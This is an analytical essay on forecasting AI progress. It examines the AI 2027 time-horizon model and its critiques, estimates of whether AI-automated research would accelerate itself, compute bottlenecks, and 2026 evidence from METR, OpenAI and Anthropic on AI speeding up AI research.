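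In Kremer's model, a smaller population grows more slowly, so a lower starting point delays the singularity. The AI 2027 model instead sets the first doubling time separately from the horizon and shortens it by 10% with each doubling, whatever the starting horizon. If the 10% rule tied doubling time to task length, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need 16 years for its next doubling, because it would be 36 doublings further back on the same curve. The forecasters argued that length matters, suggesting that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, but their model never uses task length to determine how fast the horizon grows.

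### The critique and the reply

titotal accepted that a curve with an infinity in it could be a useful approximation over a short period, but wanted evidence for this particular curve. There were only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and found almost no difference in how well they fitted. One was the steepening curve with each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last, which becomes infinite by 2030. The other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. Yet the original model fixed the reduction at exactly 10% in every simulation, with no allowance for uncertainty.

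One reason the forecasters gave for expecting the trend to steepen was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal replied that, if so, the interval between models had been longer than their release dates suggested, which would mean slower underlying progress. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The forecasters also cited the faster growth of 2024 and 2025, but titotal thought this could equally be a switch to a faster exponential or a temporary burst.

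The forecasters paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding errors. In the version based on time horizons, correcting the errors and making a few improvements moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, nearly doubling the wait from the model's publication. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Fixing one bug titotal had found in how the model handled faster research moved the date by nine months.

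In their reply, the forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but argued that an imperfect model together with intuition was better than intuition alone. They still defended the steepening curve and thought they should have given it more weight. The corrections changed the forecast a great deal but did not settle the disagreement about the curve's shape.

Early results did not settle the question either. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter called this strong evidence against AI 2027, whose published graph showed 4 hours by the end of the year. But titotal had already established that the graph did not come from AI 2027's model. With median settings and without any speed-up from AI research, the model's steepening branch gives about 28 minutes for August 2025, while a steady seven-month doubling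 time gives 22. GPT-5's result was about midway between the two.

Another problem is that performance on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared two sets of projections with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on work inside those companies. At 80% success, the AI 2027 scenario's horizons were more than 110 times longer than the companies' own figures, and estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 to 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in either projection.

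### Does an unlimited horizon force the curve to bend?

The data are not decisive, so the case for faster-than-exponential growth depends mainly on the argument that an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches.

The original AI 2027 write-up expressed uncertainty about this, because METR measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it beats a human. People also fail more often on longer tasks. If skilled humans completed 40% of ten-year projects and an AI completed 45%, the AI would be better, but its 50% horizon would still be shorter than ten years. In their reply to titotal, the forecasters argued that an AI better than humans at every length has an infinite horizon by definition. That follows if the horizon is the task length beyond which humans outperform the AI, but not if it is the length at which the AI's success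 rate falls to 50%.

Even if the end point is infinite, the bend could come too late to affect the forecast. At a constant doubling time of 131 days, the 50% horizon would grow from 12 hours to ten years of work in less than four years. An AI could therefore reach a threshold as demanding as Lifland's around the end of 2029 without any steepening, although reaching it at the 80% success rate would take longer.

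The forecasters' second argument does bear on when the bend would come. Long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, which a worker uses repeatedly within one project. An AI that has learned these skills for month-long tasks may need to learn little more for year-long ones. titotal doubted this because an amateur might finish a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long project needs expertise, and because AI companies have fewer examples of long tasks to train on. The forecasters describe at least a possible mechanism, and if they are right, later doublings will need less additional training. But neither side measured how much training each doubling had needed.

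METR's January 2026 note said the end-point argument is a good reason to expect the trend to steepen eventually. But it warned that the AI Futures model's date for the first AI able to automate coding can range from 2028 to 2050, depending on how much easier each doubling is than the last, and that there is little data on this.

### Steepening from easier tasks or from faster research

The horizon's growth could also accelerate because AI speeds up AI research, even if long tasks never become easier to learn. The AI 2027 model included both effects. It applied a research speed-up to every branch, so the horizon grew faster than exponentially in calendar time even in the branch where the doubling time was constant before the speed-up.

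One way to separate the two causes of acceleration is to measure progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in algorithmic efficiency. If every tenfold increase in effective compute produces three doublings of the horizon, but the first increase takes twelve months, the next ten and the next eight, the horizon's growth accelerates because research is going faster. If each increase takes twelve months, but the first produces three doublings, the next four and the next five, growth accelerates because longer tasks are getting easier to learn.

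The horizon on METR's chart could grow faster than exponentially because AI is speeding up research, because each doubling is 10% easier than the last, or because companies are spending more on computing each year. The chart can't distinguish these explanations because it plots the horizon against release dates. Plotting the horizon against effective compute would show a steady exponential under the first explanation and a curve that still bends upwards under the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI's help with research. If that is right, it supports the first explanation but not the second.

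## When AI-automated research would accelerate itself

When AI systems do the research that improves AI software, the same chips can do more and more research. If better software halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, a data centre can run twice as many, and they can improve the software again. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the research workforce.

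### The condition for acceleration

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such AIs. The table shows what happens if each further doubling takes either 3 or 1.5 times as many papers as the last.

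| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (rising by half) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research becomes harder in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce and progress slows, while in the second, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, growth would be exponential.

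The idea production function from Kremer's model, dA/dt = g × L^ψ × A^φ, gives the general condition. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research labour L is proportional to A. With units chosen to make L equal to A,

growth rate of A = g × A^(ψ+φ−1)

This is the growth equation with B = ψ + φ − 1. Growth accelerates if B is above 0, which is the same as saying that

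r = ψ / (1 − φ)

is above 1.

Suppose ψ is 0.6 and φ is 0.5, so r is 1.2. When software efficiency doubles, there are twice as many AI researchers, but because they duplicate some of one another's work, they get only 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as much done. A further 1% improvement now takes 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much work. The growth rate therefore rises by about 7%, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If ψ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8. Twice as many researchers then get only 1.32 times as much done, which is less than the 1.41 times needed, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

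At first these two cases look much alike. If the first doubling takes a month, software becomes 32 times as efficient after 4.4 months in the first case and 5.8 months in the second. A millionfold improvement takes 11 months in the first and three and a half years in the second. Only the first curve reaches infinity, which it does after 15 months.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. An r of 1.2 can also come from a ψ of 1 and a φ of 1/6, in which case each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson's examples assume a ψ of 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before. If the first takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. A burst of fast progress after AI takes over research would therefore not show that r is above 1.

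### Estimates of r

Forecasters can estimate r before AI does any of the research. When growth is steady, technology improves at r times the growth rate of research effort, as in Kremer's calculation for the modern economy. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort therefore gives r. For example, if software efficiency and human research effort both triple every year, r is 1.

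This ratio has been high for chips. Bloom and colleagues' figures for Moore's law imply an r of 5, and Eth and Davidson give about the same value for the graphics chips used in AI. Growth in chip density did not accelerate, though, because people rather than chips did most of the research.

Much of the later work on AI software relies on a 2024 survey of methods by Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho, which estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson also cite Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition and 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning. They thought these figures left out new abilities and gains made after a model's main training, and that including either might double r. Their best guess was 1 to 4, which they then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and AI researchers on fixed chips would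 not.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ran a model many times with parameter values drawn at random from plausible ranges. They estimated about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. Both figures assume that AI has already automated AI research.

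The other estimates differ mainly in how they measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers, then tried a measure combining staff and computing power at OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar combination and assumed that both effort and efficiency tripled each year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, used staff numbers alone.

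| Source | Software | Research effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho | Computer chess | – | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | Mostly researchers | – | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed chips |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | – | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
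| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Staff and computing | about 0.96 | – |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | Staff and computing | about 1 | – |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are close to 1, and nearly all the ranges include 1. The feedback loop is well identified, but a forecaster can't determine from these figures whether it would accelerate or slow down.

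### More AI researchers or better ones

The basic model treats a better AI as equal to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, enough first-year students could do the work of a leading researcher. In Tadepalli's alternative, research consists of many tasks, none of which can fully replace another. AI can do some of them, and people have to do the rest.

Growth then accelerates only if AI improves fast enough in two ways. It must become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, or too few AI systems will be available to do research, and it must learn the remaining tasks, or the people doing them will delay the rest of the research. Tadepalli measures progress on the remaining tasks with METR's time horizon, and assumes task lengths are distributed so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

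Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for research to accelerate itself. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks. Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of random draws from the plausible ranges, although Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower value in 80% of the draws. If efficiency does have the lower value, the rapid growth in task length is less informative about acceleration than the cost of running an AI at a fixed level of performance.

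Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI doing only part of the research. Their condition multiplies r by how much AI capabilities improve when software becomes more efficient, and by how much research effort rises when capabilities improve. If r is 1, growth sustains itself when each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raises research effort by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for recent models was 9%, and they expected it to rise.

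### Why r is hard to measure

Estimates of software progress vary widely. A model may improve because of better algorithms, more computing power or better data, and researchers usually count whatever computing power doesn't explain as software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with threefold in an earlier estimate for language models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Tadepalli cites, retrained old AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training.

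These differences are large enough to change the answer. If research effort grows about 2.4-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses, then r is about 2.1 with sixfold progress, 1.3 with threefold progress, and 0.1 when counting only the gains that don't depend on scale. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

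Research effort is also hard to count. Language models use techniques from computer vision, and companies borrow from universities, so a count of one company's staff or one field's papers misses some of the work. Staff counts also include people who do no research. Ho and Whitfill think total effort, including universities, has probably grown more slowly than effort at the leading companies, so measuring all of it would raise the estimate of r.

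Even an accurate figure for the past might not apply once AI does the research. The estimates come from periods when research effort grew perhaps two- or threefold a year, whereas automation could multiply it by a thousand. The equation implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes, which is impossible if researchers have to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next. Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover.

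### The need for computing power

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas. A promising new training method may fail, and often the only way to find out is to train a model with it. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips could think of far more experiments than today's staff, but they couldn't run more of them. Running the AI researchers would also use some of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

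How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero the two are like cars and drivers, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. Between zero and 1, extra labour helps, but only up to a ceiling. If labour and computing power count equally today, an elasticity of 0.5 means that unlimited labour could at most double the pace of research. At 0.83 the ceiling is 32 times the present pace, close to the figure of about 30 in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

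Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each case implies for the feedback loop. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, growth accelerates without limit only if φ is above 1. But with φ above 1, even a constant number of human researchers would cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but its effect is scaled by labour's share. Ho and Whitfill put that share at a third, which cuts all their estimates of r to a third, so that even the highest, 1.89 for language models, falls to 0.63.

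Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If companies buy much more computing power per employee when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, computing power and employees are good substitutes. Their estimate was 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing power per employee.

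The second version measures computing power by the number of experiments it can support at close to the size of the latest models. Computing power became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell. For example, if the price halves while models need ten times as much computing power, each such experiment costs five times as much. As these experiments became more expensive, companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they could not use labour instead. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

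The same spending therefore looks like a choice to buy something cheap if researchers need computing power in general, or a forced purchase of something expensive if they need experiments at the frontier. The data are too weak to show which is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they set it at a third of the computing power used for training. The second version adjusts for training computing, which puts nearly the same number on both sides of the equation and leaves little variation for prices to explain.

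Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to find ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for a given kind of experiment, so the same chips can run more of them. Automated researchers could also experiment on smaller models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. They could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and work on methods that need little training. But if each experiment has to match the latest models, more efficient software doesn't increase the number of experiments, because the latest models use it too.

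A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the ratio of labour to computing power had varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson replied that this was a persuasive answer to the simple version of the objection, but less persuasive if research requires experiments near the frontier.

Gundlach and colleagues' results raise a related problem. If most software gains help only at larger scales, they might stop when the supply of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues discuss one possible answer, that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more chips, and would look for other methods if the supply were fixed. Nobody has tested this at a leading company.

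### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that rapid growth would last even if it began. He points out that advocates need growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is a much stronger claim than saying AI will speed up research for a while. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and cites the 1960 population equation as a warning.

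He gives four further reasons for doubt. Good ideas become harder to find, and even a small decline in research productivity compounds over many rounds of improvement. A single bottleneck can limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of a procedure becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, it runs only ten times faster. Growth also runs into physical limits, as it has with transistors. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in measures such as chess ratings and weather prediction.

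Ideas do get harder to find, but the condition on r already accounts for this. The research workforce also compounds from round to round, so the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. With r at 1.2, every doubling makes further progress 41% harder and raises research output by 52%, no matter how many doublings came before. Thorstad would need evidence that r is below 1 or will soon fall below it. Physical limits on transistors are also less relevant to a loop that runs on existing chips.

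The argument from linear gains depends on the scale of measurement. A fixed gain in chess rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor, so when the rating rises linearly, those odds grow exponentially. Thorstad invited advocates to name a measure of performance that had grown exponentially. METR published one the following year, although its time horizon is no more obviously a measure of intelligence than a chess rating is.

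Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Tadepalli's model faces a bottleneck if AI is slow to learn the remaining human tasks, and so does Whitfill and Wu's if labour can't replace experiments. Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers also applies to the estimates of r. Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would produce proportionally more intelligent systems, citing Alan Turing's early work on computers. Thorstad replied that a single early case is little evidence of whether the pattern will continue. The estimates of r use far more data, but they too come from a limited stretch of progress, made mainly by human researchers.

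### What would end the loop

Even if r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because some calculations need a minimum amount of computing power, and r approaches zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the first AI systems that can automate research to be close to the limit. They expect training those systems to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests much room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings, before reaching the limit, so an explosion could be enormous even though it would eventually end.

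Acceleration could stop much sooner if AI improves only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs an AI's calculations on a chip. If that code already runs at half the maximum possible speed, researchers can at most double its efficiency. Similarly, if training an AI involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, making one a hundred times more efficient doesn't quite double the efficiency of the whole. Progress would accelerate while AI improved the easier process, then stall once the other used most of the computing power. A forecaster who estimated r during the acceleration would get a value that was accurate at the time but badly misleading about the following year.

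A shortage of chips or data could also end the acceleration, even if there were still better algorithms to find. Companies could build more chips, but that would take time and money.

Training the most capable systems has also taken months, and a system can't help with research until it is trained. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If software became 30 times more efficient, developers could train a system with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. If training could keep getting shorter, the time it takes would delay an explosion but not prevent one. A fixed minimum time for any step would rule out a singularity date, as in Solomonoff's example.

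## Measuring whether the AI research feedback is running

The condition on r applies once AI does all the research. In late 2026 people were still doing part of it, so researchers looked for a weaker form of the loop. In this form, AI makes the staff of AI companies more productive, their extra work speeds up research, and faster research gives them better AI.

### How much faster AI makes the staff

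The cleanest experiment, and also the oldest, is reported in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). 16 programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

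*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that METR's February 2026 follow-up found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

The companies' own figures are much higher. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated the speed-up at 4 times on average, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. People in the 2025 trial misjudged even the direction of the effect, so the figure of 4 is hard to trust. METR (2026) had already given little weight to another Anthropic staff survey, on what its models could do, because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. The rise is harder to dismiss because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, a constant tendency to exaggerate would not produce it.

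Counting code avoids relying on opinions, but it doesn't measure research directly. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR's *Notes* also summarise a test in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks. But in the same collection, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

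Research also needs computing power, so making staff faster speeds up research by a smaller factor. With Ho and Whitfill's labour share of a third and an elasticity of substitution of 1, progress rises with the cube root of labour, so doubling the pace takes eight times the labour. The last column of the table applies that rule to each figure, as if it held for all research work.

| Measurement | Date | Speed-up of staff | Implied speed-up of progress |
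|---|---|---|---|
| METR's randomised trial | Early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| METR's follow-up | February 2026 | 1.04–1.2, probably too low | 1.01–1.06 |
| Private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | By August 2026 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | April 2026 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 8, an overstatement | 2.0 |

The figures differ partly because they cover different people, tools and kinds of work. A programmer who knows a project well gains less from AI than one writing something new in an unfamiliar language. But the estimates in the table range from a feedback loop that had barely started to one that had doubled the pace of progress, and a forecaster can't choose between them without looking at progress directly.

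### Loss as a measure of progress

Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before. The text is split into small pieces called tokens, and the loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

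Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this measure, which he also calls log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted AI companies to agree on a common measure for safety standards. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for newer models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In natural logarithms, those figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and more than 45% for the right token.

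*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss record of 13 models, scored on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would have predicted a slowdown, because each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing power.

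The factor of seven depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was, and progress in that period was not steady. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at the fitted rate, and then hardly changed for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, and that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5. So part of the fall in 2026 brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had already reached by making a model bigger.

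Loss also does not track what the finished systems can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The difference in scores came largely from reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, loss broke sharply from its trend while two indices of overall capability did not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning.

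Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that a similar avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent rate and more than three years at the earlier one. The forecast therefore depends on why the rate changed and on a guess about which abilities appear at which loss. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted the loss at which any ability would appear.

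### Why the loss fell faster

AI help with research may have caused the break, but the timing counts against that explanation. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, and the research behind them comes before that. Much of the work on a model that appeared in early 2026 must therefore date from 2025, when METR's experiments found little or no speed-up. AI help is a more plausible cause of the improvements later in 2026.

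gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then it solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power that it had acquired in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model that appeared around the break as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat.

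Two years of progress at 0.022 a year would total only 0.044, well under half of the fall between February and November. But that comparison isn't fair, because the stalled years are why the earlier average is so low. A backlog would also take time to use up, since a company can combine improvements and enlarge its models over several training runs.

OpenAI's chart plots loss against release date, so it can't show whether the loss fell because of better methods or only because training runs used more computing power.

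The measurement may also have changed. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the models after GPT-4 look worse than they were and the slow period looks slower. This could inflate the factor of seven, but a change in 2024 would not produce a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

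| Explanation | What one would then expect to see |
|---|---|
| AI research labour | Loss at a given amount of training computation keeps falling faster through 2027, most of all where AI does most of the research |
| More computing power | The break disappears from a chart of loss against training computation |
| A backlog of human research | The fall slows once OpenAI has used up the backlog, even though its AI keeps improving |
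| Changed measurement | The break disappears on other samples of text, with loss counted per character |

OpenAI could test the second and fourth rows with data it already has. Outsiders need either another year of results or a record of which improvements AI found to distinguish the effect of AI labour from that of a backlog. More than one explanation can be partly true, and a backlog followed by help from AI would produce a curve much like the present one.

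### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR had better access at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

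The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

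Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. METR also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had said in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document.

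The figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, which applies if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra judged that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning version of the threshold.

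Critics offered other readings of the same scores. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but thinks the internal models' scores rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that a jump fits quite well if the pace afterwards also rises to 1.63 times the earlier pace, which is a smaller acceleration than METR's central estimate.

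*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of comments begun that year and still in use, raises a more serious challenge. OpenAI's pace on the same kind of index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason in writing before they answer, and nobody attributed that speedup to AI doing research. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have done so later. The pace at the leading edge of the field has not doubled twice. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration on three of four measures. The exception tests models in a restricted setting that reinforcement learning had not targeted, which suggests that the new training method caused the acceleration.

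METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If a late-arriving training method caused the speed-up, Anthropic's pace should change once and then hold steady. If AI is driving it, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and other companies that rely on AI for research should speed up again without a comparable change of method. One year of scores isn't enough to tell which is happening.

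### Algorithms, data and computing power

The loop is stronger if progress comes mostly from better methods, since AI can search for methods but can't simply produce more chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

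Those wrong guesses matter for earlier estimates of r, because anyone who overestimated the growth of computing power underestimated the gains from software. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company may train its final model on modest hardware after using far more hardware to discover how to train it. In that case, the better algorithms depended partly on computing power.

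"Algorithmic progress" also includes improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the sixfold yearly gain in the Rosetta Stone estimate. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, so they would miss gains that appear only at large scale.

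AI can select, clean and write training data, and may be better suited to this than to inventing new designs. But some of the past gain came from collecting more of the web, which extra research labour can't repeat indefinitely.

### What forecasters made of the evidence

The AI Futures Project treated METR's assessment as its most important new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its rate without that help, which put the feedback loop five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts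 at virtually all tasks before 2028.

This was a large revision. In August, Eli Lifland's median date for the automation of coding alone, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

The date in the August forecast depends heavily on how much AI already speeds up staff. One simple version assumes that the gain from AI (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated when the speed-up reaches 20. A speed-up of 2 in August 2026 then gives a date of May 2028. A starting value of 1.04, the bottom of METR's February range, gives spring 2030, and a starting value of 4, from Anthropic's survey, gives autumn 2027.

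By November the forecasters had several methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because most of the methods extend short recent trends and rely heavily on data from one company. The group also selected the runs of its main simulation in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. But even the most aggressive version of the simulation had given a speed-up that large a less than 4% chance. Selecting those runs assumes that the model was right and an unlikely setting was true, but the mismatch could instead mean that the model is wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model and reached no firm conclusion.

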